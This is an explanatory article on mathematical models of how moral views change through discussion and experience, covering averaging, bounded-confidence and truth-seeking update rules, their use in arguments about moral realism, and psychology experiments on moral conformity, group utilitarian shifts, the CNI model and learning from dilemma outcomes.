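# Models of how moral views change through discussion and experience in artificial agents

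## What a model of moral change has to represent

A model of moral change is a set of rules, exact enough for a computer to run, for how an agent's views of right and wrong change through discussion and experience. The agents are usually simulated people, though in newer work some are large language models that play a role and converse. Most of the mathematics comes from opinion dynamics, the study of how opinions in a population change as its members influence one another, which goes back at least to a model of group influence that J. R. P. French published in 1956. Researchers often run the mathematics as an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals each follow simple rules and the researcher observes the whole population. Philosophers have used such simulations to argue about whether moral facts exist, and builders of AI systems that must follow changing human values need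 some account of how those values change.

A woman eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it. Over dinner, two friends argue that farmed pigs suffer for a taste she could do without, and she goes home less sure. Some months later she visits a slaughterhouse for work and comes out thinking that killing animals for food is wrong.

Her view changed twice, for different reasons. At dinner she learned what her friends think and heard their arguments, which is *social influence*. At the slaughterhouse nobody argued with her, and her view changed because of something she went through herself. This is *personal experience*, which also includes the results of an agent's own choices and its ties to particular people. In real life, each can lead to the other. Her friends may have talked her into the visit, and she may later use what she saw there to argue with her brother, which would be social influence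 on him. But a program needs a separate input for each, and modellers do separate them. In *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, Vallinder and Olsson (2013) distinguish "communication" from "inquiry", which they define as any way of changing a belief that does not rest on information from someone else in the network.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds on his page *Moral Judgment* that moral reasoning affects judgement mainly between people, as they talk, gossip and argue. If he is right, a model of solitary reasoners misses most of what reasoning does. His claim doesn't rule out a large role for experiences such as visiting a slaughterhouse, because it is only about reasoning.

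### Three ways to write down a moral view

In their survey *Opinion Dynamics*, Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) define a model by a network of who can influence whom, a set of starting opinions and an update function. The update function, or updating rule, is the formula or procedure that gives an agent's next view from its present view and what it has just heard or experienced. Modelers have to decide what kind of thing a view is before they can write this rule.

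The simplest option is to represent a moral view as a yes/no position, such as whether eating meat is acceptable, but this can't show someone becoming less sure. In the voter model, each agent copies the position of one neighbour picked at random. In the majority model, each agent takes the position that most of its neighbours hold and keeps its own in a tie. The majority model represents only conformity, since agents adopt the majority's view because it is the majority's, whatever reasons anyone gives. It would have made the woman at dinner switch sides because she was outnumbered two to one.

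Gustafsson and Peterson's *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement* (2010) represents a moral view as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is maximum condemnation of a practice, 0.5 is moral neutrality and 1 is maximum praise. Vallinder and Olsson object that people normally consider abortion permissible in certain circumstances, not permissible to some degree. In their own simulation, each agent's number is its confidence in a yes/no claim. So in one model 0.7 can mean that an agent thinks a practice is rather good, while in the other it can mean that the agent is 70% sure the practice is allowed. The same formula applied to both describes two different psychological processes.

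Some models combine the two formats. *Fairness in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a small family of hybrids in which a continuous private state underlies a discrete opinion that others can see. The woman after dinner might be at 0.45 in private and still order the steak, and her friends would see only her order.

The richest of the usual formats is a set of weights on moral considerations. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, supplies a list of these considerations. It traces moral concerns to a small number of innate psychological systems, on which each culture builds its own virtues. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) used five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Across four studies, liberals endorsed and used harm and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives drew on all five more equally.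 Haidt's page lists liberty as a sixth. Harm, fairness and liberty concern individuals, while the other three bind people into groups.

An agent with weights judges an act by adding up its weighted scores on several considerations. Suppose the woman's Sunday roast scores −1 on harm and +1 on loyalty, because it is what her family does together. With a weight of 0.4 on harm and 0.6 on loyalty, the total is +0.2 and she approves. With the weights swapped, the total is −0.2 and she disapproves. A change in her weight on harm also affects her views on leather and animal testing, which would not happen if the model kept a separate number for each issue. Weights also let the model distinguish two possible effects of the slaughterhouse that a single number cannot separate. It may have changed her values by making her care more about harm, or it may have left her weights unchanged and taught her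 that the animals suffer more than she had assumed, which is a change in her factual beliefs.

### Averaging, attachment and limited confidence

Three updating rules underlie much of the work on views that vary by degree. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* puts all three into one notation, where xᵢ(t) is the view of agent i in round t and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights, including the one on itself, sum to 1.

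DeGroot averaging takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent's next view is the weighted average of everyone's present views:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

If three people hold views of 0, 0.5 and 1 and each adopts the equally weighted average of all three, everyone is at 0.5 after one round and stays there. More generally, if every agent gives some weight to every other, the group reaches consensus from any starting point. Lasting division requires something like two subgroups whose members give weight only to views within their own subgroup, and each subgroup then settles on its own view. In 1964, R. P. Abelson complained that so many models produced universal agreement that he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the split communities that field researchers kept finding.

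One answer is that people do not let go of where they started. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, agent i keeps an attachment gᵢ, between 0 and 1, to its first view, and only the remainder is open to influence:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

With the same three people, equal weights and g = 0.5, the group average is 0.5, so each person's new view is half their first view plus 0.25. The new views are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their average is still 0.5, so the views stop changing, closer together than they began but not in agreement. The group can now reach consensus only if all the agents with some attachment to their first views agreed at the start. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person listens to no one, and under plain averaging with the same weights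 the other three would all have moved to 75.

The attachment can be read in more than one way. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) treats it as stubbornness, with agents defending their positions while they discuss. Shirzadi and colleagues describe a fixed private opinion alongside a public one that responds to the neighbours. The difference is large for moral views. On the first reading, the person who went from 0 to 0.25 has changed her mind a little. On the second, she believes what she did before but has learned to say something milder, and discussion will never change her private belief. The formula and the record of what people said are the same on both readings. However, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), researchers have validated the formula in experiments with small and medium-size groups, which they have not done for many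 of its rivals.

Bounded confidence answers Abelson in another way. Agents heed only those whose views lie within a distance ε of their own, and they take the plain average of these views, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.3, the three people never influence one another, because their nearest neighbours are 0.5 away, and their views stay at 0, 0.5 and 1. A modest increase in ε to 0.5 is enough to bring them to full agreement. Their views move to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after one round and all reach 0.5 after the second. The spacing of the views matters as much as the limit. When Gustafsson and Peterson spread 50 agents evenly between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.3 produced consensus because agents in the middle linked the extremes. With a limit of 0.1, the population split into separate clusters.

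Vallinder and Olsson find it a poor picture of trust to say that we distrust, and so ignore, people merely because they disagree with us. Trust would then depend only on what a person thinks at the moment and not at all on their track record. The woman at dinner listened to two people whose views were far from her own, presumably because they were her friends.

### A pull from outside the conversation

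None of these rules has a place for the slaughterhouse. Agents may have formed their first views through experience, but once the conversation starts, as Hegselmann (2022), in *Two-armed bandits versus Carnapian truth seekers and epistemic free riders*, points out about the original bounded confidence model, no signal from the external world enters it. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added one. In the extended Hegselmann–Krause rule a fixed value T pulls on each agent with a strength α:

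xᵢ(t+1) = αT + (1 − α) × (average of the views that agent i heeds)

If all the agents start at 0, with T = 1 and α = 0.2, they agree, so the average is their common view. That view moves to 0.2, then 0.36, 0.488, 0.590 and, after five steps, 0.672. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to T, so the distance after r steps is 0.8 to the power r. In general, the distance shrinks by the factor 1 − α per step. Kurz and Rambau (2014) prove this for an agent on its own in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*.

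When agents disagree, their views may not move steadily towards the true value. If the earlier three agents, at 0, 0.5 and 1, have a confidence limit of 0.3 and the same pull towards 1, they hear only themselves for three rounds. The two lower views climb to 0.488 and 0.744, while the third stays at 1. The gaps are now under 0.3, so the agent who had the true value all along starts to listen to the one in the middle. This temporarily makes her view less accurate, dropping it to about 0.90 before she eventually returns to 1.

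Such details have little effect on the long-run outcome. Hegselmann and Krause proved that, under rather weak conditions on the social process, a group reaches consensus on T if every member has even a slight inclination towards it, and that under certain conditions a single truth seeker can lead everyone to T. Kurz and Rambau proved that when only some agents have this inclination, all of those agents still converge on T. The others need not do so if their views are too far away for anyone to influence.

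### What the pull could stand for in morality

T is easy to interpret in science, where it might be the weight of an object, but in ethics what it represents is disputed.

Gustafsson and Peterson read it as a moral fact. Their target was a form of moral realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes realists as holding that moral judgements are true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on human attitudes or practices; most add that we can know some of these truths. The argument from disagreement against realism is that if moral facts existed and shaped our opinions, people would disagree about ethics no more than they do about chemistry. They disagree much more, so either there are no moral facts or those facts do not shape our opinions.

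To test the first step, they simulated 50 agents over 1,000 rounds with a confidence limit of 0.1. Each agent gave its own previous view a weight of 200, the average of nearby peers a weight of 1, and each nearby authority, such as the Pope or Greenpeace, a weight of 3. Authorities came and went, sudden shifts moved blocks of opinion up or down, and new agents with slightly random views replaced old ones. Views stayed scattered without a moral fact, but adding one with a weight of only 1 produced consensus, even when they raised the number of authorities from five to 50. They also ran the simulation 10,000 times with settings up to 50% higher or lower and got similar results. They concluded that moral facts about abortion probably do not exist or do not affect us much, since people have not reached consensus on it.

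Simple arithmetic explains much of why agents in Gustafsson and Peterson's model converge on the moral fact. An agent with no authority in range and no disagreeing peers gives the fact a weight of one part in 202, or about 0.5%, in each round. After 1,000 rounds, only 0.7% of the original distance between the agent's view and the fact remains. The authorities pull in different directions, each for a limited time, so the fact's constant pull has the larger effect in the long run. The argument therefore depends on how long a round lasts. At this rate the distance halves in about 140 rounds, which is under twelve years if a round is a month and 140 years if it is a year, the longest they allow. With year-long rounds, the century or so of free debate about abortion that they mention would not have been enough to halve the distance. They also concede that disagreement can persist despite the fact's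 pull when there are seven permanent authorities, each with 20 times the fact's weight but only over views close to its own.

Vallinder and Olsson raised a different challenge by changing the model. In their simulation environment, Laputa, agents hold some degree of confidence in a claim such as "abortion is morally permissible", consult their own moral faculty, exchange arguments, and use Bayes' theorem to revise both their confidence and their trust in one another. When the faculty was set to be right 75% of the time, the average society had a majority on the side of the truth and a substantial minority against it, close to the 70–30 split that Vallinder and Olsson take to be normal for moral conflicts. Their evidence for that figure is thin, because they rely on the fact that most nations have rejected capital punishment, which doesn't show how individuals divide. An equal split was also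 compatible with a reliable faculty. If agents begin by distrusting each other, they count an argument for a claim as evidence against it. Two agents who both lean towards the claim can then lower each other's confidence by arguing for it, until one becomes doubtful enough to argue against it and they end up certain of opposite views.

A realist may also decline to assume that moral facts influence opinion. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, defends objective moral truths but is agnostic on whether moral facts cause anything. If they cause nothing, α in the formula is zero, and no simulation of T's pull is evidence for or against T's existence. Gustafsson and Peterson accept this limit, since their argument targets only moral facts that influence opinion.

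Agreement doesn't straightforwardly support realism either. DeGroot averaging yields consensus without T. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) raise the related worry that people who infer moral facts from a consensus assume that the views in it are largely independent, which social influence undermines. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, reverses the usual argument by claiming that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we should expect a lot of disagreement, but we find little, so realism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have also used disagreement to support realism. Whether agreement or disagreement supports realism therefore depends largely on assumptions about what changes people's opinions, and people have to write those assumptions down to build a simulation.

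T could be read less contentiously as a signal about welfare, such as how much pigs suffer. An anti-realist can accept that signal, because it is an ordinary fact that changes the views of people who already care about suffering. If everyone converges, it is because they share that concern and are responding to the same facts. Someone who doesn't care about suffering has an α of zero. Calling such agents "ignorants", as mathematicians do, would prejudge whether their indifference is a form of ignorance.

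T could also represent each agent's own experience, with a different value Tᵢ for each agent. With no confidence limit, the formula then becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen rule again, with experience in place of the initial view. If three friends all start at 0, their experiences point to 0, 0.5 and 1, and α is 0.5, their views approach 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This is the same spread as before, even though they started in agreement. On this reading, discussion narrows the differences that experience creates but never removes them, and neither realism nor its denial follows.

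### Four questions for any model

This suggests four questions to ask about any model of moral change: what represents a moral view, what changes it, what data test the model, and what the model leaves out. In Gustafsson and Peterson's model, a view is a number that changes in response to the agent's own past, its peers, authorities, shocks and a moral fact. The model is tested against only one coarse observation, that people still disagree about abortion. It leaves out the reasons people give each other.

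These models tend to do worst on the question about data. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tuned four models on early rounds of the European Social Survey and then used each later round to predict the next. Two were bounded confidence models, including the Hegselmann–Krause rule, and the other two drew more on psychology or experimental data. The score was 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of predicting no change, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a copy of the previous round scores 0. The procedure worked on data generated by one of the models, provided opinions in the data moved enough. On six real series, including British attitudes to immigration and religious belief in Portugal, the scores were around zero. Tuning had mostly frozen the models, for example by pushing the confidence limit towards zero so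 that nobody influenced anybody.

That is a bad result, but it covers only four models, which don't include DeGroot averaging or the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The test also compared whole populations from one round to the next, without following individuals. Small groups talking in a laboratory may well follow a rule that nations do not. Still, reproducing a familiar pattern, such as persistent disagreement, is a much easier test for a model than prediction.

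A single number leaves out, among other things, the logical connections between beliefs. *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (Riegler and Douven, 2009) replaces the single number with many logically connected beliefs, and the true value with a true theory. Suppose the woman believes that needless suffering is wrong and comes to believe that her dinner causes it. She now has a reason to change her view of the dinner even if nobody else at the table has changed theirs, and an average of the views around her would not reflect that reason.

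## How discussion changes people's moral judgements

Every updating rule rests on an assumption about people, for instance that they average the views around them or copy the majority. Psychologists can test such assumptions. In the best-known test, which involved no discussion, Solomon Asch asked people in the 1950s to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given an obviously wrong answer. In about a third of trials, people gave the wrong answer too.

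### A planted majority

Moral versions of Asch's experiment keep the actors but ask about moral dilemmas instead of the lengths of lines. For *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024) ran one over Zoom with 120 adults. Some answered alone, while the others answered aloud after four actors posing as participants. On eight of the twelve dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. On the other four, they gave mixed or unsurprising answers to avoid suspicion.

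In one dilemma, a doctor can kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nobody who answered alone accepted this, compared with 15% of those who had just heard four actors accept it. In all eight dilemmas, answers moved towards the actors' by 8 to 18 percentage points, about 14 on average, but only four of the shifts were statistically significant.

The shifts are more similar when measured as a share of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the actors. When the actors rejected breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb, approval fell from 78% to 62%, so about a fifth of the people who would have approved switched sides. Assuming that nobody moved away from the actors' view, this share is between 14% and 21% on all eight dilemmas, whereas under the majority model it would be 100%.

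The actors gave no reasons, so this is conformity in the strict sense. It can lead people to judgements that are hard to defend on any principle. In another dilemma, a clinic director can cut short a woman's dialysis, which will kill her, to spare two other patients a couple of days of nausea. Acceptance of this choice rose from 5% to 23%.

Earlier face-to-face experiments found much the same. In one by Kundu and Cummins (2013), described in Keshmirian's doctoral thesis on moral judgement in groups, people followed the majority when judging both permissible and impermissible acts. Lisciandra and colleagues (2013) found conformity when people answered aloud, but not when they read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. This suggests that being heard matters, although in other studies people conformed after only reading statistics about what most people think.

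One such study, by Bostyn and Roets (2017), found that people conformed more to deontological majorities, which put moral rules such as "do not kill" first, than to majorities that judged by consequences. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, object that Bostyn and Roets measured judgements only after showing people the majority, so their data can't show who changed their mind. The asymmetry also did not appear in the Zoom experiment. On its four dilemmas about direct personal harm, actors who rejected the harm moved answers by 11 and 16 points, and actors who accepted it moved them by 15 and 17.

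How much people conform to a majority also depends on the topic. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked 132 preschoolers, whose average age was under four, to make judgements alone and again after watching two peers answer wrongly. The children conformed on moral questions, social conventions and the lengths of lines, but most strongly on conventions. A model that gives each neighbour one fixed weight for all topics would not capture this difference.

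### Groups that talk a dilemma through

In a discussion, people hear each other's reasons and often have to agree on an answer. Most experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Psychologists call approval of the harm "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, though someone can approve of the harm without holding that theory.

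For *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) brought 73 people into a Munich laboratory in 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately rated 16 scenarios from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). In every scenario, a character breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Half were sacrificial dilemmas and half were closer to ordinary life, such as keeping quiet about the infidelity of a friend's partner. Each group then discussed eight of the scenarios for three minutes each and agreed on a joint rating. Finally, everyone privately rated all 16 again.

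The first private ratings of the discussed scenarios averaged 3.99, and the joint ratings averaged 4.25. This difference, the utilitarian shift, is small, but in the statistical model it means roughly 45% higher odds of a more approving rating. Curşeu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction among 221 students in 67 groups.

DeGroot averaging with equal weights cannot produce the shift, because it leaves the group's average unchanged. Unequal weights could produce it if the more utilitarian members had more influence. The Munich data are consistent with this, since the joint ratings stayed below those of each group's most utilitarian member, which averaged 4.76. Groups whose members leaned utilitarian in private reached more utilitarian verdicts.

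### Why groups might shift

The Munich results are evidence against the idea that groups become more utilitarian because they think harder. That idea fits the dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which quick emotional reactions favour the rule against harm and slower reasoning favours the greater good. A group hears more arguments and spends more time on them, so it should end up more utilitarian. But if those arguments had persuaded people, the change should have lasted in their private ratings. The second private ratings were almost identical to the first, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no change" by about 16 to 1.

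Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami prefer an explanation based on stress. Even imagining breaking a moral rule feels bad. In earlier experiments, stress made people less utilitarian, while an anti-anxiety drug made people more utilitarian. If being in a group calms people, they should find it easier to approve of the harmful act together, and should return to their old views once they are alone.

To test this, they repeated the experiment over Zoom with 70 people in 15 groups and added an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. As predicted, anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private stage. But it was lower still after the second private stage. If lower anxiety makes judgements more utilitarian, ratings should have been most utilitarian at that stage, and they were not. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami attribute the low anxiety to a carry-over from the discussion and leave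 open why it had no effect on judgement. Anxiety may also have fallen because people got used to the dilemmas, which the experiment could not check because no group repeated the task without a discussion.

Discussion might also change judgements for social reasons. People tend to trust those who refuse to do harm, so group members might want to look principled, but that would shift judgements in the opposite direction to the one observed. They might also want to look clever and decisive, or feel closer to one another after talking. The Zoom experiment measured both and found that neither was linked to the ratings. Shared responsibility is harder to rule out, because no one person is responsible for a joint verdict and people may expect to regret it less.

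### The CNI model

These explanations disagree about what changes inside the judgement, and an ordinary sacrificial dilemma cannot settle the matter. Someone who approves of pushing a man off a bridge to save five may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or just be inclined to act. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng, in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe and review, separates these with three numbers between 0 and 1:

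- C is sensitivity to consequences for the greater good.
- N is sensitivity to moral norms.
- I is a general preference for inaction over action.

The model treats a judgement as a sequence of up to three steps. With probability C, the person picks whichever option has the better consequences. If consequences don't settle it, then with probability N the person does what the norm says. If the norm doesn't settle it either, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. In the classic dilemma, consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, so

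P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Researchers cannot solve for three unknowns with one equation, so they write each dilemma in four versions. In the dialysis case, the norm forbids acting and the costs of acting exceed the benefits. If the two other patients would die without the machine, it becomes a classic dilemma. In the other two versions, the norm requires action. For example, a chef can stop a waiter from serving a dish that would kill a murderous president. The norm is to save him, but the country may be better off if nobody does. If the president were harmless, both the norm and the consequences would favour stopping the waiter.

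The table shows why four versions are enough. It starts from invented values of C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5 and changes one at a time. Each cell is the percentage of people who would choose to act.

| Version of the dilemma | Start | C rises to 0.4 | N falls to 0.125 | I falls to 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs (classic) | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
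| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | 80 | 85 | 65 | 95 |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | 60 | 45 | 45 | 75 |

All three changes look the same in the classic version, but each produces a different pattern in the other versions. Researchers find the values of C, N and I that best fit all four rows.

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, applied the model to groups. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but the two did not differ in N or I. The N result is some evidence against the stress account, at least the version in which company makes breaking a rule less unpleasant, which should lower N. The I result is similarly some evidence against the idea that shared responsibility makes groups more willing to act, which should lower I.

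The result depends on the order of the steps. Norms determine a share (1 − C)N of all judgements. In the table's second column of numbers, this share drops from 40% to 30% although N stays at 0.5. So groups may be as sensitive to norms, in the model's sense, as individuals are and still base a smaller share of their judgements on norms.

Group discussion also appears to affect moral judgements differently from individual reflection. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to norms, but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their general preference for inaction. Talking to others, or having to agree with them, seems to draw attention to outcomes. Language models also become more utilitarian in groups, though Keshmirian, Baltaji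 and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, find that the reasons vary from model to model.

### Groups that shift the other way

The utilitarian shift isn't universal. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, studied 61 groups of three in China, whose members already knew one another. Participants decided, alone and as a group, whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The share choosing to pull it fell from 45.5% alone to 35.5% in groups among young adults, and rose from 77.4% to 84.6% among adolescents. The two age groups responded differently to being in a group, but neither change was statistically significant on its own, so the adults' drop on this dilemma is suggestive at best.

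Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found a clearer decline in Japan. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, they gave 119 female students the same dilemma three times. After five seconds' thought, 52.9% favoured pulling the lever. This fell to 43.7% after they had thought for as long as they liked, and to 37.0% after five minutes' discussion in groups of three or four. The larger drop therefore came before the discussion. Further thinking may also explain some of the second drop, and the study had no comparison group without discussion to rule this out.

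Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that the students were avoiding responsibility more than following a rule. Agreement with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" rose over the session, and it predicted refusal to pull the lever more consistently than agreement with statements about dignity and rights did. If they are right, discussion can make people more or less willing to act, depending on how it affects their sense of responsibility. A joint verdict may dilute that sense, while talking to classmates may remind people that others will judge them for acting.

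The direction of the change also depends on the kind of question. When Ueshima and colleagues (2021) had people discuss how to divide limited resources, the joint decisions were less utilitarian and less equal, and favoured whoever was worst off. Building a fixed shift towards utilitarian judgements into a model of discussion would therefore be a mistake.

### What people say and what they believe

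Someone who gives the majority's answer may not believe it. Psychologists often use a distinction Herbert Kelman drew in 1958, which the teaching website Simply Psychology summarises. In *compliance*, people go along in public but keep their own view. In *internalisation*, they come to hold the new view themselves. Between the two is *identification*, in which people take on a view because of their tie to a person or group.

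A researcher can only tell persuasion from politeness by asking participants again in private, which many experiments don't do. The Zoom experiment with actors didn't record participants' judgements before or after the pressure. Jiang and colleagues and Curşeu's team compared private choices with group choices, but neither team asked for private choices again afterwards. Their results could reflect anything from complete persuasion to mere politeness.

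The Munich experiment asked participants for their private ratings again after the discussion, and they seem to have agreed to joint ratings that they did not share. This fits the interpretation of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule in which only the public opinion changes. Calling the joint ratings insincere would be harsh, because they were compromises and nobody had claimed them as personal views. The results of the Zoom follow-up are less clear. The average rating was 3.87 in private before the discussion, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 in private afterwards, so more than half of the shift remained. The final private average did not differ significantly from either of the other two, so the discussion may have persuaded participants to some extent.

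The students in Japan gave their final answers individually and did not have to agree with anyone, so those answers are better evidence of private change. Two studies of conformity cited in Keshmirian's review had conflicting results. In Rom and Conway (2018), participants changed their public answers to suit an observer but not their private ones. Cornwell and colleagues (2019) found that private attitudes generally followed a publicly announced majority.

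Recent work on group chats concerns politics, where many disputes are also moral ones. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, reports two experiments that randomly assigned people to conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning chats with AI agents playing their coworkers. Those in the conservative chats expressed more conservative positions, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own politics. This is good evidence that a group's political leaning changes what people say, but on its own it does not show that anyone's beliefs changed. Someone fitting a model to chat logs would easily confuse a change in what people say with a change in what they believe.

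### When divided groups agree

Sacrificial dilemmas rarely divide people into hostile groups. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments on issues that do, in which a mediation procedure helped small groups to agree. Sigman and Ariely, two members of the team, demonstrated the basic task with a TED audience. People rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable various actions were, such as shutting down an AI that has feelings, and also rated their confidence. They then had two minutes in groups of three to find a rating that all could accept.

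People with extreme views are usually more confident than people in the middle, many of whom are simply unsure. But some people are confident about a middling answer, and Navajas and colleagues call them "confident grays". Sigman and Ariely think confident grays see merit in both sides. Groups that included them were much more likely to reach consensus.

Bounded confidence models offer part of an explanation, since agents in the middle can link the extremes. However, they treat a confident rating of 5 and an unsure one identically. A model would need a second number for confidence, which might represent how strongly an agent holds to its first view or how much it influences others. Even then, it would not capture the argument that a confident agent in the middle may contribute, which each side can recognise as partly its own.

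### Reasons or other people's intuitions

Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) predicts much of this. On his account, a moral judgement begins as a quick intuition, and the reasoning that follows mostly defends it. Other people can change the judgement more easily than private reflection can, either by giving reasons that trigger a new intuition or just by making their own views known. The woman who went home from dinner less sure about eating meat may have responded to her friends' arguments, to the image of a suffering pig that those arguments brought to mind, or to the disagreement of two people she likes.

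Asch-style experiments support the last of these routes, since the actors offer no arguments. The evidence on private reasoning supports Haidt less. Japanese students changed their answers after thinking alone, and the people in Kara-Yakoubian's report became more sensitive to norms by considering their own reasons. Older research in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg found that adults' moral views could change when they talked with a partner whose reasoning was slightly more advanced than theirs. Surveys that link the arguments available to each side with long-run changes in public opinion also suggest that an argument's content matters.

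Haidt can accept most of this, because he never denied that other people's arguments change minds. The remaining dispute is about how they do so. If reasons work only by triggering intuitions, a vivid but invalid argument should persuade about as well as a vivid and valid one. If people assess the reasons, the invalid argument should persuade less well, especially when they have time to think. None of these experiments varied the quality of the arguments, so their results can't show which account is right.

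### What a model should reproduce

An agent needs at least two views, one it states and one it holds, each with its own updating rule. Roughly one agent in six should switch its stated view when four people all disagree with it and give no reasons. That rate should fall sharply if even one of the four disagrees with the other three, as it does in research on Asch's task. Simple averaging would not reproduce this drop, because losing one of four opposing views would reduce their influence only moderately.

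A model of joint verdicts should add a term to the average of the members' views, because a group can settle above or below that average. The term should depend on the issue and the population. It should be positive for the Munich scenarios and possibly negative for the trolley problem among Chinese young adults. A natural way to model this shift is through the weights agents place on moral considerations. If discussion temporarily raises the weight on consequences, the verdict shifts without any agent giving up a norm, and the agents can return to their old weights afterwards.

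The hardest parameter to set is how much of the change should last. People in these experiments discussed each dilemma for a few minutes, and the Munich and Japanese researchers asked for their private views again within the same session. Anyone running a simulation for hundreds of rounds has to assume a rate at which stated views become private ones, and single-session estimates range from none of the shift in the Munich laboratory to more than half of it on Zoom.

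## How personal experience changes people's moral judgements

The effect of experience on moral judgement is harder to study than the effect of discussion, because psychologists can't let people cause a death to see what they learn from it. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) used written dilemmas instead. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants made a choice, read its outcome and went on to the next dilemma.

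### Thirteen choices and their consequences

Each dilemma set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, which here meant comparing how many people each option would probably help or harm. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. If the participant pushes him off, he will probably die, but the people below can climb out. Cost-benefit reasoning therefore supports pushing him, despite the rule against killing.

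Maier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two worlds, which affected what they read next. In the cost-benefit world, cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly, so pushing the man saves everyone else, and everyone drowns if he is left alone. In the rule world, the man soon loses his footing and falls if he is left alone, which clears the ladder, but if he is pushed, he drags the ladder down with him and nobody else gets out. He dies in all four endings. Participants then rated the outcome from −100 (extremely bad) to +100 (extremely good).

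The rule at stake varied across the 13 dilemmas. In five of them, the rule called for action, such as quitting a job that involves experiments on animals, so participants could not do well simply by learning to act or to hold back.

In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last in the cost-benefit world, and fell from 56% to 44% in the rule world. The effect was clear, but about a third of the people in the cost-benefit world still followed the rule after 12 dilemmas in which doing so would never have gone well.

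Before each choice, participants also rated how morally right the proposed action was. These ratings changed less than the choices did, and the change was significant in only some of the experiments, so the evidence that outcomes affected moral judgements is weaker than the evidence that they affected choices. Maier and colleagues suspect that some participants took the question to be about the act itself, regardless of its consequences.

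### Did the change carry over?

After the dilemmas, participants filled in a questionnaire on whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good. In the first three experiments, people from the cost-benefit world scored 0.42 to 0.56 standard deviations higher than people from the rule world. On a questionnaire about sticking to moral rules, the gap was smaller, at 0.17 to 0.20.

In the second experiment, participants divided £200 of real money between a charity that promotes human challenge trials, which infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and a charity that funds conventional medical research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision. People from the cost-benefit world gave the challenge-trial charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others. In the third experiment, which had 834 participants and three pairs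 of charities, the overall difference in donations fell just short of statistical significance.

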